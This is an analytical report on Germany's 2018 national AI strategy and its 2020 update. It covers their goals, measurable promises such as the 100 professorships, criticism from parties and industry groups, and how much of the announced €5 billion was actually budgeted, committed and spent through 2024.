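# Germany's national AI strategy of 2018 and its 2020 update: aims, money and results

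## The November 2018 strategy: aims, measures and the first €3 billion

Germany's federal cabinet adopted the Artificial Intelligence Strategy (*Strategie Künstliche Intelligenz*), the government's first national plan for artificial intelligence (AI), on 15 November 2018 under Chancellor Angela Merkel. The plan covered research, business, work, public administration and law. The government intended to provide about €3 billion for it up to 2025, and raised that sum to €5 billion in 2020. The ministries of Education and Research, of Economic Affairs and Energy, and of Labour and Social Affairs wrote the strategy and shared responsibility for it.

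Much of this was outside the federal government's direct control. Germany's sixteen states, the *Länder*, run the universities and provide most of their funding, so new professorships need the states' cooperation. Companies make their own decisions about technology, and the government was most concerned about the *Mittelstand*, the small and medium-sized firms that make up much of German industry. The German Federal Government's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2018) acknowledged that the large majority of firms, especially smaller ones, had no experience with AI applications.

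### Motives and drafting

The main motive was worry about falling behind. Holger Hansen of Reuters, who saw a draft two days before adoption, reported that the government wanted to close a gap with America and Asia in software-led innovation and feared for Germany's export-focused manufacturers.

In its key points for the strategy, published in July 2018, the federal government conceded that American and Asian firms dominated the business of linking up user data, which gave them an advantage in AI too (Bundesregierung 2018). It saw an opening in data from companies, production processes and products, arguing that competition there was only beginning and that the market would in time be much larger. It thought Germany's manufacturing base, strength in logistics and skilled workforce put the country in a good starting position.

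Merkel also argued that prosperity and Europe's ability to defend its values and protect privacy depended considerably on leadership in AI, in an interview quoted on the German Federal Government's web page about the strategy's adoption, *AI – a brand for Germany*. The research minister, Karliczek (2019), told the federal parliament (the Bundestag) in the speech *Zur Strategie Künstliche Intelligenz* that Germany had to keep up in the competition between the United States and China but would go its own way and never accept total state control.

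The ministries drafted the strategy in about four months, after the cabinet adopted the key points on 18 July 2018. That same month Harhoff, Heumann and colleagues (2018), in *Outline for a German Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, argued from outside government for a broad strategy built around an AI "ecosystem", meaning strong networks between science, companies and society. The ministries then held an online consultation with associations, institutions and businesses. According to the announcement on the government portal de.digital, they took account of 109 comments and of discussions with experts at six specialist forums. The November text shares the paper's emphasis on a broad approach. The ministries wrote that they would not concentrate on individual methods or applications, because nobody could reliably predict which would succeed.

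Other governments had less of a part in the strategy. In a written answer to a parliamentary question (*Kleine Anfrage*) from the Left party, the Bundesregierung (2018) stated that it had studied other countries' AI strategies but had not coordinated its own with any of them, although first talks with France about a joint network had begun. In an answer to the Greens, the Bundesregierung (2019) confirmed that it had not agreed the strategy with the Länder either, but planned to talk to them during implementation. This was a weak point from the start, because the best-known promise in the strategy concerned university posts, and the Länder are responsible for universities.

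### Three goals and twelve fields of action

The cabinet set three goals "of equal ranking". The first was to make Germany and Europe a leading centre for AI and so safeguard Germany's competitiveness. The second was to ensure that AI was developed and used responsibly, for the good of society. The third was to integrate AI into society ethically, legally, culturally and institutionally, through public dialogue and active policy.

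The strategy derived twelve fields of action from these goals. Four covered research, innovation competitions, transfer to business, and start-ups. Two covered the world of work and the training and recruitment of skilled staff. The use of AI in public administration, the supply of data, law, and technical standards had one field each. The last two covered cooperation at home and abroad, and dialogue with society.

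Some measures were definite commitments, such as amending the Works Constitution Act so that works councils, the elected bodies that represent employees within a firm, would clearly have a say when employers introduce AI. In many other cases, the ministries promised only to "examine" or "consider" a step, such as a new law on employees' data or public or private bodies to audit algorithms. The summary is also sometimes firmer than the chapters. In the summary, the government said it would press ahead with a trustworthy data infrastructure, including a cloud platform, but in the chapter on data it said only that it would "consider" establishing one.

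### The promises open to later checking

Six promises were specific enough to check later, though few had a date. The table shows what the German Federal Government wrote about each in 2018.

| Promise | Quantity | Date | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional AI professorships | At least 100 | None | No count of existing posts |
| National network of centres of excellence and application hubs | At least 12 | None | Existing centres included, but not counted |
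| AI trainers for small and medium-sized firms | At least 1,000 firms contacted a year | At least 20 trainers in 2019 | New service at existing advice centres |
| Flagship AI applications for the environment and climate | 50 | None | None given |
| Franco-German research and development network | Yearly call for research proposals | First steps "in the coming months" | Existing centres in both countries |
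| German AI observatory | One | None | New body |

Some of these targets were less ambitious than they might appear. Seven of the twelve centres already existed, according to the federal government's February 2019 answer to the Greens. These were four centres for machine learning, two for big data, and the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), a long-established public-private institute. The strategy therefore promised five new centres or hubs. The trainers' target counted contacts with firms, whether or not those firms went on to use AI. In the same answer, the government referred to 1,000 "company contacts" a year, which could include repeat contacts with the same company.

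The professorships were the harder promise to keep. The government planned to fill them by recruiting experts from abroad with the help of the Alexander von Humboldt Foundation, by expanding teaching at the centres of excellence, and through a programme open to all universities. When the Greens asked how long this would take, the government gave no date and said only that it was confident of creating the right conditions with the Länder.

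The observatory was to monitor the spread of AI and assess its effects on work and society. The government later said it would set up the observatory during 2019 inside an existing think tank of the labour ministry. The flagship applications were part of a plan that also included a cloud for environmental data and criteria for judging the environmental impact of AI itself.

The larger aims had no such markers. The government did not define what would make Germany a "leading centre for AI", by what year it should become one, or where it stood in 2018. It left the same gaps in its hopes that "AI made in Germany" would become a recognised quality mark and that AI business models would become top exports. The ministries promised to monitor companies' use of AI regularly but set no target for it. They also did not say how large the "considerable increase" in companies founded out of research institutes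 should be.

In the preamble to their question to the federal government, the Greens described the strategy as a largely accurate collection of challenges. Their main criticism was that it lacked what a strategy should provide, namely clear priorities and goals with target years and indicators. The government replied that AI was developing too fast for reliable predictions about particular fields of application, and that setting priorities among them would narrow its options. This is a fair reason not to choose between fields such as medicine and mobility, but it doesn't explain the absence of dates and baselines, which a government can set without picking a field.

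### The money as planned

Only a small part of the announced €3 billion was in a budget at the time. The strategy refers to €500 million in the 2019 federal budget "for 2019 and the following years". According to the federal government, this consisted of €50 million to spend in 2019 and €450 million in commitment authorisations, which allow ministries to award grants and sign contracts with payments due in later years. In February 2019 the money was still blocked because the ministries had not yet agreed on the overall plan required for its release.

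The lead ministries also had about €92 million for AI measures in their own 2019 budgets. The research ministry held €61.5 million of this, the economics ministry €29.9 million and the labour ministry less than €1 million. Funding was unequal even though the strategy's three goals may have ranked equally, and the German Federal Government had said when it adopted the strategy that most of the funds would go to research. The gap probably overstates the difference in intentions, since several of the labour ministry's measures were still being designed.

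For the rest of the €3 billion, the government counted on "a certain fraction" of the planned growth in research funding, which was meant to help raise Germany's research and development spending to 3.5 per cent of national product. It did not say how large the fraction would be. Part of the sum was therefore money already earmarked for a broader purpose. The €500 million did go beyond the July key points, when the government had intended to pay for every measure out of existing ministry budgets. It was impossible to tell in 2018 how much of the remaining €2.5 billion would be additional. When the Greens asked for a breakdown by year, and between new and existing measures, the government referred them to future budget rounds.

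In the strategy, the ministries expected the €3 billion to have a "leverage effect", with business, science and the Länder together adding at least as much again. The web page on the strategy's adoption mentions only private investment and puts the result at "an additional six billion euros" by 2025. "Additional" is presumably a slip, since €3 billion matched by €3 billion makes six in total. The ministries did not explain how they would measure the effect, or how they would separate investment prompted by the strategy from what companies would have spent without it.

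### Weak AI, security and ethics

The ministries limited the strategy to what they called "weak" AI, as distinct from "strong" AI, meaning systems that match or exceed human intellectual capabilities. Weak AI is concerned with "the solution of specific problems using methods from mathematics and computer science", and its systems can optimise themselves. The definition covers five kinds of technology: automated deduction and proof, knowledge-based systems that imitate expert judgement, pattern recognition including machine learning, robotics, and interaction between people and machines through language, images or gestures.

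This definition ruled out very little that existed in 2018. It covered older rule-based software as well as neural networks, and the federal government told the Left party that it did not restrict what funding programmes could support. But because the ministries had set strong AI aside, they planned no measures for systems that might match or surpass human abilities. They dealt with attacks on AI systems, discrimination, opaque decisions, surveillance and job losses.

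On IT security, the strategy aimed to protect AI systems against manipulation, for instance through redundancy and conventionally programmed emergency software, and to use AI to detect anomalies in networks. The Federal Office for Information Security was to play a key role. The government also considered it no longer sufficient to place duties mainly on the operators of critical infrastructure, and wanted adequate commitments from hardware and software makers too.

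The German Federal Government was more cautious on ethics and regulation. It advocated "ethics by, in and for design", which meant considering ethical questions at every stage from research to use, and promised to fund research into AI systems whose decisions people can follow. It considered existing law a sound basis and announced a review for gaps, especially where algorithms might discriminate. In the consultation, some participants had feared that stricter rules would deter investment, while others had wanted opaque AI decisions to be regulated.

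Two advisory bodies were just starting work on these questions. The government's Data Ethics Commission contributed recommendations to the strategy, but its final report was not due until autumn 2019. The Bundestag's Enquete Commission on AI, a group of members of parliament and outside experts, did not report until autumn 2020. Partly because the two bodies' work was still under way, the government described the strategy as a framework that it would develop further at the beginning of 2020.

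### First reactions

Criticism began with the July key points. The journalists Fanta and Kurz (2018), in *Eckpunkte für neue KI-Strategie*, objected that the key points contained neither a definition of AI nor a sum of money, and predicted that researchers would relabel their fields as AI to share in the funding. They also accused the government of treating science as a supplier to business and of listing wishes, such as decisions that citizens can understand, without saying how to achieve them. The November strategy supplied both the definition and the sum, but the definition was too broad to do much to prevent relabelling. Fanta and Kurz had also complained that the key points omitted military AI, which the cabinet left to the "competent ministries" in November.

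Once the sum was known, critics focused mainly on it. The day before the strategy was adopted, Bitkom (2018), the association of Germany's digital industry, calculated that €3 billion came to €500 million a year and said this was far too little for a technology the government considered so important. That calculation assumes six years of spending. Over the eight years the strategy names, 2018 to 2025, the average is €375 million a year, which strengthens Bitkom's argument. The association welcomed the 100 professorships but asked for measures to keep graduates in the country, and warned that billions for basic research would be wasted if regulation prevented companies from using the results.

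*Germany tries to catch up on AI* (2018), a report by Germany's international broadcaster DW, quoted Michael Feindt, a professor and founder of an AI company, who called the plan a good start but "not very much". He pointed out that Microsoft or Google invested far more in AI in a single year. The report also compared the German sum with the €1.5 billion that France planned to invest over five years and a Chinese plan for an AI industry worth $150 billion by 2030. The French figure averages €300 million a year, which is less than Germany's average, but France has a smaller economy. The Chinese figure is the size of an industry, so it cannot be compared with a government budget.

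The federal government defended the amount on similar grounds. It told the Greens that the €3 billion covered only the federal budget, so any comparison had to add the German states' contributions, and that the figure excluded spending by German companies. It also argued that most US federal money for AI was in the defence budget, and that public spending could not replace business investment.

In *Künstliche Intelligenz weitergedacht*, Schüle, Westphal and Tack (2018), three Bundestag spokespeople for the Social Democrats (SPD), backed both the €3 billion and the aim of making Germany a leading location for AI. They were concerned about how the money would be used. They argued that the public would accept AI only if it followed ethical guidelines, and that it had to serve the welfare of employees as well as raise productivity. The SPD, which governed in coalition with Merkel's Christian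 Democrats, led the labour ministry, one of the three ministries now responsible for carrying out the strategy.

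## From the first-year review to the December 2020 update

On 15 November 2019, exactly a year after the cabinet adopted the strategy, the federal government published an interim report, *Zwischenbericht Ein Jahr KI-Strategie*. It begins with statistics on AI in Germany and then lists what the ministries had started in each of the twelve fields of action.

Some entries covered promises made in 2018. The economics ministry had 33 AI trainers in its advice centres for smaller firms, more than the 20 it had promised for that year. The research ministry planned to double its funding for the existing centres of excellence by 2022. In 2018 the government had only wanted to "consider" a shared data infrastructure. By October 2019 it had presented a concept for one, called GAIA-X. The labour ministry now planned to open the AI observatory in March 2020 instead of during 2019.

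Most of the other entries described work that was just starting. The research ministry had announced 15 new funding measures. The economics ministry had selected 16 projects from more than 130 proposals in an innovation competition, and these were due to run from 2020 until 2022 or 2023. The list shows what the ministries were funding. It gives little evidence of effects, because projects that had not started could not have changed how companies or hospitals work. It also doesn't distinguish work the grants made possible from work that firms and universities would have done anyway.

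The statistics had a similar weakness, since several described Germany before the strategy could have had much effect. Germany's fifth place worldwide for AI publications came from a 2018 study by the publisher Elsevier. The business initiative appliedAI counted 214 AI start-ups, 62 per cent more than a year earlier, but it did so in June 2019, when the strategy was seven months old. A February 2019 count of 192 professorships with an AI focus was more useful, because the promise of 100 additional posts had lacked a starting figure.

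On the same day, Bitkom (2019) called the implementation "disappointing". Its managing director, Bernhard Rohleder, complained that there was still no sign of the 100 professorships, as only 30 had been advertised. The government gave the same number in the interim report but presented it as progress. The 30 posts were probably the Humboldt professorships for researchers from abroad, which the research ministry expected to fill by 2024.

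Rohleder also said that the "modest" €500 million a year had achieved almost nothing. That figure, however, was Bitkom's average for the whole strategy and far more than the additional money available in 2019. His other objection was that the strategy was too broad. He argued that general support for AI made limited sense because almost all software would soon involve it, and that Germany should concentrate on autonomous mobility and personalised medicine. The government had refused to make such a choice in 2018.

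### The stimulus package

The update came in December 2020, almost a year later than planned. In June 2020, the coalition had already raised planned federal spending on AI up to 2025 from €3 billion to €5 billion as part of its coronavirus stimulus package.

In the update, the Bundesregierung (2020) said it wanted to use the additional €2 billion to modernise computing facilities, buy new supercomputers, and open up pools of data that researchers and firms had not been able to use. It also wanted to secure the centres of excellence for the long term and connect them with regional companies through "application hubs". It hoped to build AI clusters with an international reputation, which could become the basis of a European network.

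The government did not give an amount for any of these purposes. The Free Democrats (FDP), a liberal opposition party, asked whether the government would set benchmarks for the new money. In November 2020 it replied that it had not yet decided how to design the measures. Three weeks later, in the update, it was still drawing up an overall plan for dividing the €2 billion. The update therefore does not show which of the new measures the stimulus package would pay for. The government also required full and permanent funding from elsewhere for any further costs.

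### The Enquete Commission and its influence

The Bundestag's Enquete Commission on AI finished its work while the ministries were preparing the update. Its task was to examine the social responsibility that comes with AI and the technology's economic, social and ecological potential, and to recommend action to lawmakers. Its 19 members of parliament and 19 outside experts began work in September 2018 and held 94 meetings, including those of the six project groups. Five groups dealt with the economy, the state, health, mobility and the media, and the sixth with work, education and research.

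The commission's final report, published on 28 October 2020, runs to about 800 pages. Schröder and Röspel (2020), two of the commission's members, reprinted passages from it for trade union readers. They noted that members added 71 dissenting opinions and six replies to them. The commission addressed its recommendations to the Bundestag, the federal government and the Länder, according to *Enquete-Kommission KI veröffentlicht Ergebnisse* by the Christian Democrat politician Andreas Steier.

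The commission recommended a common European approach to AI risk that could include certification, approval procedures and voluntary commitments. It opposed treating all AI with suspicion and wanted to limit requirements to high-risk applications, with transparency requirements that depended on how critical a system was in its particular use. It wanted to keep the balance between privacy and innovation in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, and to use codes of conduct and certification to clarify how the regulation applies to AI. It also suggested examining whether deliberately re-identifying people from anonymised data should be a criminal offence.

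The commission was stricter about some uses of AI by public authorities. Because courts must be able to review the reasons for an official decision, it concluded that where the law leaves authorities discretion, they cannot use a system whose reasoning is hidden. This ruled out neural networks for such decisions, at least for now.

Schröder, a former board member of the service-sector union ver.di, also compared the report with 21 of the union's demands. He found full agreement on 15, partial agreement on four and none on two, which were state-supported part-time work for training and protection for whistleblowers. This is the reading of one member with an interest in the result, but it suggests that the commission went well beyond economic policy. Bitkom (2020) also praised the report as a reference work of lasting value.

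In its November answer to the FDP, the government said it had followed the commission's work closely and taken the results into account. In the update, it wrote that it was taking up "relevant impulses" from the commission in all fields of action, but it did not identify any of them. In February 2021, Cotar, Espendiller and Schulz of the right-wing AfD submitted a set of parliamentary questions, *Fortschreibung der KI-Strategie der Bundesregierung*, asking where in the text the government had used the recommendations.

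The Enquete Commission and the government both wanted requirements to depend on risk, and both supported standards and certification. But these ideas were already circulating. The Data Ethics Commission had proposed risk-based rules in October 2019, and the European Commission had published a white paper on AI in February 2020. Both the Enquete Commission and the government referred to the white paper. The ministries also said the update resulted from seven expert forums of their own.

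The short interval between the final report and the update doesn't settle whether the ministries used the commission's work either. The Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz had summarised preliminary results by early September in *Projektgruppe „KI und Arbeit, Bildung, Forschung“* (2020), so the ministries could have drawn on them before the final report appeared. The government claimed to have used the commission's findings, but the documents do not connect any measure with a particular recommendation.

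### What changed and what continued

The cabinet adopted the update on 2 December 2020. The ministries regrouped the twelve fields of action into five focus areas: people, research, transfer and application, the regulatory framework, and society. They also prioritized fighting pandemics, protecting the environment and climate, and European and international networking.

The table compares the main commitments in the two documents.

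| Subject | 2018 strategy | 2020 update |
|---|---|---|
| Planned federal money up to 2025 | About €3 billion | €5 billion, with the split of the extra €2 billion still open |
| New AI professorships | At least 100, no date | 100, over several years |
| Centres of excellence and application hubs | At least 12 | At least 12, with permanent funding planned for five university centres |
| AI applications for environment and climate | 50 | Larger programme, no number |
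| AI trainers | At least 20 in 2019, reaching 1,000 firms a year | Larger programme, no number |
| Franco-German network | First steps "in the coming months" | Further development, open to other European countries |
| AI observatory | New body | At work since March 2020, with indicators planned |
| Separate law on employees' data | Under consideration | Still under consideration |

Much of the update continued existing work, and it omitted two figures from 2018. The target for centres and hubs stayed the same, but the government now counted six existing centres instead of the seven it had counted in early 2019, probably because it listed them by location, with a single entry for Berlin. The permanent funding for the university centres was new, but it depended on a scientific evaluation and on the Länder.

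In infographics published with the update, the government also explained how it expected to reach 100 professorships. Thirty would be Humboldt professorships and 30 would be at the centres of excellence. At least 30 would come from the tenure-track programme, which offers younger researchers a route to a permanent chair, and at least ten from other initiatives. The tenure-track programme is open to all subjects, and the government had told the FDP that it would not add posts for AI to the 1,000 already approved. Almost a third of the "new" AI professorships would therefore come from a general programme, and would add to AI research only if universities would otherwise have given the posts to other subjects.

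Recruitment of researchers from abroad was slow. By November 2020 only two Humboldt professors for AI had taken up appointments, and the Humboldt Foundation had originally selected one of them under its regular programme. Across all programmes, universities had filled 26 AI professorships by October 2020, according to research ministry figures cited by Cotar and colleagues. The government defended the lack of a deadline for filling all 100 professorships by citing the tight labour market and the need to leave openings for later generations of researchers. It also planned to recruit more master's and doctoral students from abroad and to urge the Länder to pay AI professors better.

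The most tangible new step in research was to speed up the expansion of the Gauss Centre for Supercomputing, an alliance of Germany's three national computing centres, to exascale capacity. An exascale computer performs at least a quintillion calculations per second. The government presented the expansion as a way to meet future peaks in demand from AI. It also planned a programme to generate synthetic data, which researchers can use where real data is scarce or sensitive.

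The pandemic was the only entirely new theme. The government planned to support AI for forecasting epidemics and assisting medical care, and an innovation competition on managing epidemic crises. The 2018 strategy already covered the environment, but the update added an application hub for the circular economy, intended to increase the use of recycled plastics, and a laboratory for analysing environmental data. The government also wanted to develop a method for assessing AI's environmental impact and a "Sustainable AI" label for systems that use little energy.

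The government promised to train advisers in chambers of commerce and trade associations, who would pass on their knowledge to smaller firms. It planned to extend its "future centres", which help firms and employees introduce AI, from eastern Germany to the whole country. It also planned a contact point in Silicon Valley for German ministries and institutions. The section on society included a platform for AI projects that serve the common good and government patronage for a free online course, *Elements of AI*.

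The update was also more specific about defence. Military AI formally remained a matter for individual ministries, but the government now described possible uses in the armed forces, from maintenance to gaining an advantage in information and decision-making. It named the Future Combat Air System, a joint project with France and Spain, as an example of a weapons programme that relies on AI.

An annex lists almost 90 further steps. Only two have a year attached, one of them 2020, which was nearly over. Many consist of "expanding", "intensifying" or "starting" a programme, so a ministry could complete them without achieving any particular result.

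The 2020 update neither restates nor revises the government's definition of AI. A footnote refers readers to the strategy's website, and the text does not mention the distinction between weak and strong AI. In practice the scope stayed the same, since the government still wanted to fund both rule-based and learning methods. The Enquete Commission had also concentrated on weak AI, but mainly on systems that learn from data. It considered AI close to human abilities very unlikely in the short or medium term. The update does not mention that possibility and contains no measures for it.

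### Safe and trustworthy AI

The government treated trustworthy AI largely as a matter of product safety. It wrote that AI products and services had to be as safe to use as any other product, and it wanted to extend Germany's existing system of standards, testing, accreditation and market surveillance to AI. It argued that clear rules would protect fundamental rights, strengthen trust and give companies more certainty when they invested.

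The standards organisations DIN and DKE had already prepared a roadmap for AI standards on the government's behalf and presented it at the Digital Summit in 2020. The next step was to develop criteria for testing whether AI systems are robust, safe, explainable and free of discrimination. The government also planned research into testing tools and into AI for critical infrastructure. In addition, it planned security standards suited to each use and a central office to certify AI used by security authorities for official tasks.

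The government looked to the European Union for legislation on AI. In 2018 it had called existing law a sound basis and promised to check for gaps. In the update it welcomed the European Commission's plan to examine whether EU law adequately covered the risks of AI, and left open whether product safety and liability rules were sufficient for products with built-in AI. It favoured common European principles and transparency in proportion to the risk. It also insisted that established standards for machine safety and health at work not be weakened.

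The annex includes a review of human rights and "possible red lines", but the government did not say which uses of AI it might prohibit. Its national plans were therefore clearer about how to test AI systems than about when to prohibit them.

### The 2019 baseline and the promised indicators

The government argued for more help to companies by citing a survey that the economics ministry had published in spring 2020. Only about 6 per cent of the firms surveyed used AI in 2019. Products and services with AI brought in almost €60 billion that year, about 1 per cent of the revenue of all firms.

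The survey also found a shortage of staff. Of the firms that used AI, 30 per cent had AI vacancies in 2019. They filled 47 per cent of these posts as planned and 11 per cent late or with a different hire than they had wanted, while 43 per cent stayed empty. These figures come from a small group, since only 6 per cent of the firms surveyed used AI and less than 2 per cent had AI vacancies. The figures also leave out firms that hadn't adopted AI for lack of staff, so they may understate the shortage.

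The survey was the first overview of its kind for Germany and covered the strategy's first full year, so it could not show whether the use of AI had risen since 2018, but it provided a baseline for later surveys.

Other figures in the update were weaker. The government cited a rise from 58 to 83 per cent in the share of Germans who could imagine communicating with AI as evidence that trust was growing, though people may be willing to talk to a machine without trusting it. In the infographics, the government also cited an increase from 214 to 247 AI start-ups as evidence that founders were setting up more of them. But these were appliedAI's counts of existing start-ups that met its criteria, and the 15 per cent increase was much smaller than the 62 per cent reported a year earlier.

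The government promised a set of indicators to follow developments and assess its measures. The first covered companies' use of AI, university teaching, publications compared with other countries, and public attitudes. The AI observatory was to publish others on work and society in 2021. The government did not set a target value for any of them, so they can show that more firms use AI, but not whether the increase is as large as the government intended. They also cannot show by themselves that the strategy caused the increase.

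In its November answer to the FDP, the government said it had no precise statistics on AI researchers in Germany and did not collect figures on where AI start-ups were growing. It attributed several gaps in its data to the lack of a commonly accepted definition of AI. It reported more than 3,400 direct contacts between the AI trainers and companies. More than half of the smaller firms supported by the advice centres later took their own steps to digitalise, but the government could not separate the trainers' effect from that of the centres' other services.

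### Criticism of the update

Bitkom (2020) responded on the day of adoption. Its president, Achim Berg, acknowledged that the update signalled how important AI would be, but said that it lacked clear priorities and that its many projects had no clear targets, which the government would need to measure success and correct its course. Berg called for another update in the next parliamentary term. He wanted the government to connect its fragmented funding programmes, and he opposed a separate law on AI, preferring to build on existing rules for high-risk uses.

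The complaint about targets is well founded, as the undated annex shows. The complaint about priorities is only partly fair, because the government did name three themes. But these did little to narrow the strategy, because the government kept supporting so many other fields, including agriculture, space travel, logistics and culture.

Before the update appeared, the FDP had similarly objected that the government was planning to invest another €2 billion without any measurable evaluation of the strategy so far. It also asked why the government had decided against performance indicators. The government answered that it was compiling indicators and developing them continuously, and that each ministry monitored its own spending under the budget rules. Such monitoring can show whether a ministry has used its money properly, but the FDP had asked whether the programmes worked.

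The dispute reached the floor of the Bundestag in April 2021, when members debated an FDP motion. In *Technologische Mündigkeit gewährleisten* (2021), the FDP's parliamentary group credited the government with laying some foundations for AI in Germany but argued that the strategy's projects were still uncoordinated and did not reinforce one another. It demanded faster implementation in view of the additional money. According to the Bundestag's committee report on the motion, also titled *Technologische Mündigkeit gewährleisten*, the FDP also wanted education and knowledge transfer to give citizens a basic understanding of the AI they use every day.

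## How much of the €5 billion was provided and spent

By March 2024, the German government had spent about €1.97 billion of the additional money for its AI strategy. That was 39 per cent of the €5 billion it had announced in 2020, and 56 per cent of the €3.5 billion it had put into the federal budget. The funding period ended in 2025, and the government does not appear to have published a final total.

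### From announcement to payment

Public money passes through four stages. The government announces a sum, which is only a political promise. Parliament provides the money when it adopts a budget that includes it, either as spending for that year or as commitment authorisations for later years. A ministry commits the money when it awards a grant or signs a contract, and spends it when it pays the recipient, often over several years.

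The announced sum can be larger than the amounts later budgeted and spent, because parliament may not budget all of it and ministries may not find projects for everything in the budget. An announcement can also include money that ministries have already spent. In August 2023, for example, the research ministry presented an AI action plan and promised more than €1.6 billion for the parliamentary term that had begun in 2021. The Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU), by then in opposition, asked why the plan contained measures worth only about €1.2 billion. According to the Bundesregierung's *Veröffentlichung, Umsetzung und Einordnung des Künstliche Intelligenz Aktionsplans* (2023), the larger sum combined what the ministry had already spent during the term, what it had committed, and its provisional plans for 2024.

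The federal government was also slow to distribute the strategy's first tranche, the €500 million in the 2019 budget. In February 2019 it told the Greens that it had not finished dividing even the €50 million available for that year among the ministries.

### Spending up to March 2024

In August 2023 the KI Bundesverband (2023), an association of almost 400 AI companies, complained that Germany had good strategy papers but was failing to carry them out. It pointed out that the government had spent only €1.28 billion of the planned €5 billion by May.

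The figure is correct and comes from the federal government's answer to the Left party in May 2023. But the association left out the government's statement that ministries had committed another €1.5 billion for 2023 to 2025. The gap between the announced €5 billion and actual spending was €3.72 billion. This included the €1.5 billion already committed to projects, another €1.5 billion that had never entered the budget as additional money, and about €720 million that was in the budget but not yet assigned to any project.

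The government gave comparable figures twice more over the following ten months. All three sets refer to the same €3.5 billion.

| Date | Spent | Committed, not yet spent | Spent and committed, as a share of the €3.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | €1.28 billion | €1.5 billion | 79% |
| October 2023 | €1.57 billion | €1.25 billion | 81% |
| March 2024 | €1.97 billion | Over €1.04 billion | 86% |

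Spending rose by €690 million between the first and the last of these dates, while the total of spent and committed money rose by only about €230 million. Most of the new payments therefore went to projects ministries had approved earlier. In March 2024, almost €500 million was still uncommitted, with less than two years left.

The German government gave the March figures in reply to the CDU/CSU, which had asked how much was left of the €5 billion "provided" in 2020 (Bundesregierung 2024). The government said it had so far provided €3.5 billion. If ministries paid all their existing commitments by the end of 2025 but made no new ones, they would have spent about €3 billion, or 60 per cent of the announced sum. If they used everything in the budget, they would have spent 70 per cent. Both estimates assume that no more money was added.

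Later government answers do not establish how much was provided and spent. *Finanzierung digitaler Projekte* (Bundesregierung, 2024), published that September, lists only projects that clearly focused on AI, because the government often could not separate AI funding from funding for other fields. The list therefore cannot be compared with the earlier totals. In December 2025, the government answered questions from the Greens about AI in science with the costs of individual programmes (Bundesregierung, 2025).

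### The missing €1.5 billion

The €3.5 billion consisted of €500 million from each of the 2019, 2020 and 2021 budgets and the €2 billion from the stimulus package. The government therefore provided all of the stimulus money, and the entire shortfall was in the €3 billion it had promised in 2018.

The government's own account from January 2020 contradicts the idea that it had planned yearly tranches of €500 million and dropped the later ones, although three more would have closed the gap exactly. The FDP had asked how the government would finance the €2.5 billion still missing after the first tranche. According to the Bundesregierung's *Ein Jahr Strategie zu Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2020), the 2020 budget contained about €508 million more in spending and commitment authorisations. The government said that with this and general research and development money, it could reach about €3 billion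 between 2018 and 2025.

So the government considered the €3 billion covered after two tranches, worth about €1 billion together. The third tranche, in 2021, added more money than the government had said it needed. The missing €1.5 billion is therefore better understood as money that was supposed to come from general research budgets than as three cancelled tranches.

The government's totals for the strategy cover only additional funds, so they cannot be used to check whether it kept its €5 billion promise if AI spending from the ministries' general budgets is also counted. The totals show that at least €1.5 billion of the promised money was never additional.

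### The wider count of AI spending

In February 2024 the German government told the AfD that it had invested €1.54 billion in AI in 2022 and 2023. At first, this seems hard to reconcile with the €1.57 billion it had reported for the whole period from 2018 to October 2023.

The difference probably lies in what the government counted. Until 2022, the research ministry reported only its share of the additional funds. With the 2023 action plan, it began to include projects that clearly involved AI but drew on other money, and the government warned that figures before and after the change were only partly comparable. The AfD had asked about all federal investment in AI, so the €1.54 billion presumably follows the wider method. The two totals cannot be added together, because payments from the additional funds in 2022 and 2023 also count as federal spending on AI. The government did not say how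 much of the €1.54 billion came from those funds.

It did give a breakdown by purpose, and a similar one for the money that ministries had already committed for 2024.

| Purpose | Invested in 2022 and 2023 | Committed for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Research funding | €730 million (47%) | €336 million (40%) |
| Start-ups and smaller firms | €209 million (14%) | €53 million (6%) |
| Infrastructure | €182 million (12%) | €61 million (7%) |
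| Professorships | €28 million (2%) | €26 million (3%) |
| Not assigned to a category | €391 million (25%) | €360 million (43%) |
| Total | €1.54 billion | €836 million |

Research clearly received the most, as the government had intended in 2018. The other shares are less certain, because the government's breakdown includes only sums that clearly belonged to one category. It leaves out a quarter of the money for 2022 and 2023, some of which may well have gone to smaller firms or computing facilities. The figure for professorships also looks too low. Three months earlier, the government had put the research ministry's payments for just two professorship programmes at about €38 million for the same two years, although this included a forecast for 2023.

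### Reasons for slow spending

Dividing the money among ministries caused an initial delay, because the 2019 tranche stayed blocked until they agreed on a joint plan later that year. The FDP complained that splitting the budget among twelve ministries made central coordination difficult. The federal government replied that the split reflected AI's many uses, and that the ministries coordinated their measures in regular meetings.

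There is less evidence that the division slowed payments after 2019. The KI Bundesverband criticised it mainly for spreading money thinly over many small measures, and wanted a few large projects with an international reputation instead. In a statement on the 2023 budget, the KI Bundesverband (2022) had already called for a joint digital budget. These objections concern how the ministries used the money, not how quickly they paid it out.

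Calls for proposals also took time. The economics ministry launched its AI innovation competition in early 2019. By November 2020, 170 consortia had submitted proposals in three rounds and the ministry was funding 20 large projects, with selection from the third round still unfinished. The research ministry's "future labs", which bring together German and foreign researchers, were due to start in the first quarter of 2020 but began on 1 May. The federal government said that the final applications had arrived late and that projects of this size needed quality checks. Delays of weeks or a few months cannot account for billions of euros.

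Multi-year grants, such as those for the Humboldt professorships, explain much more. The research ministry paid €0.12 million for the professorships in 2019 and €4.12 million in 2021, and forecast €12.47 million for 2023. It expects to pay about €45 million for the years 2020 to 2025 and another €40 million between 2026 and 2031. Almost half of this prize money will therefore reach the universities after the strategy's funding period has ended, even if every professor has started work by then. The ministry also spread about €70 million for five of the centres of excellence over 2019 to 2022.

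The research ministry's overall AI spending also rose gradually as new programmes began to pay out, from €20.5 million in 2018 to €41.9 million in 2019, €85.7 million in 2020 and €120.2 million in 2021. These figures cover only the centres and other areas that the ministry could separate from the rest of its budget.

The stimulus money first appeared in the 2021 budget, and the research ministry's 2024 budget still included €232.8 million of it.

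The pandemic is a weaker explanation. It may have disrupted individual projects, but the government did not mention it when the FDP asked why the future labs had started late. Its clearest effect was more funding, through the stimulus package.

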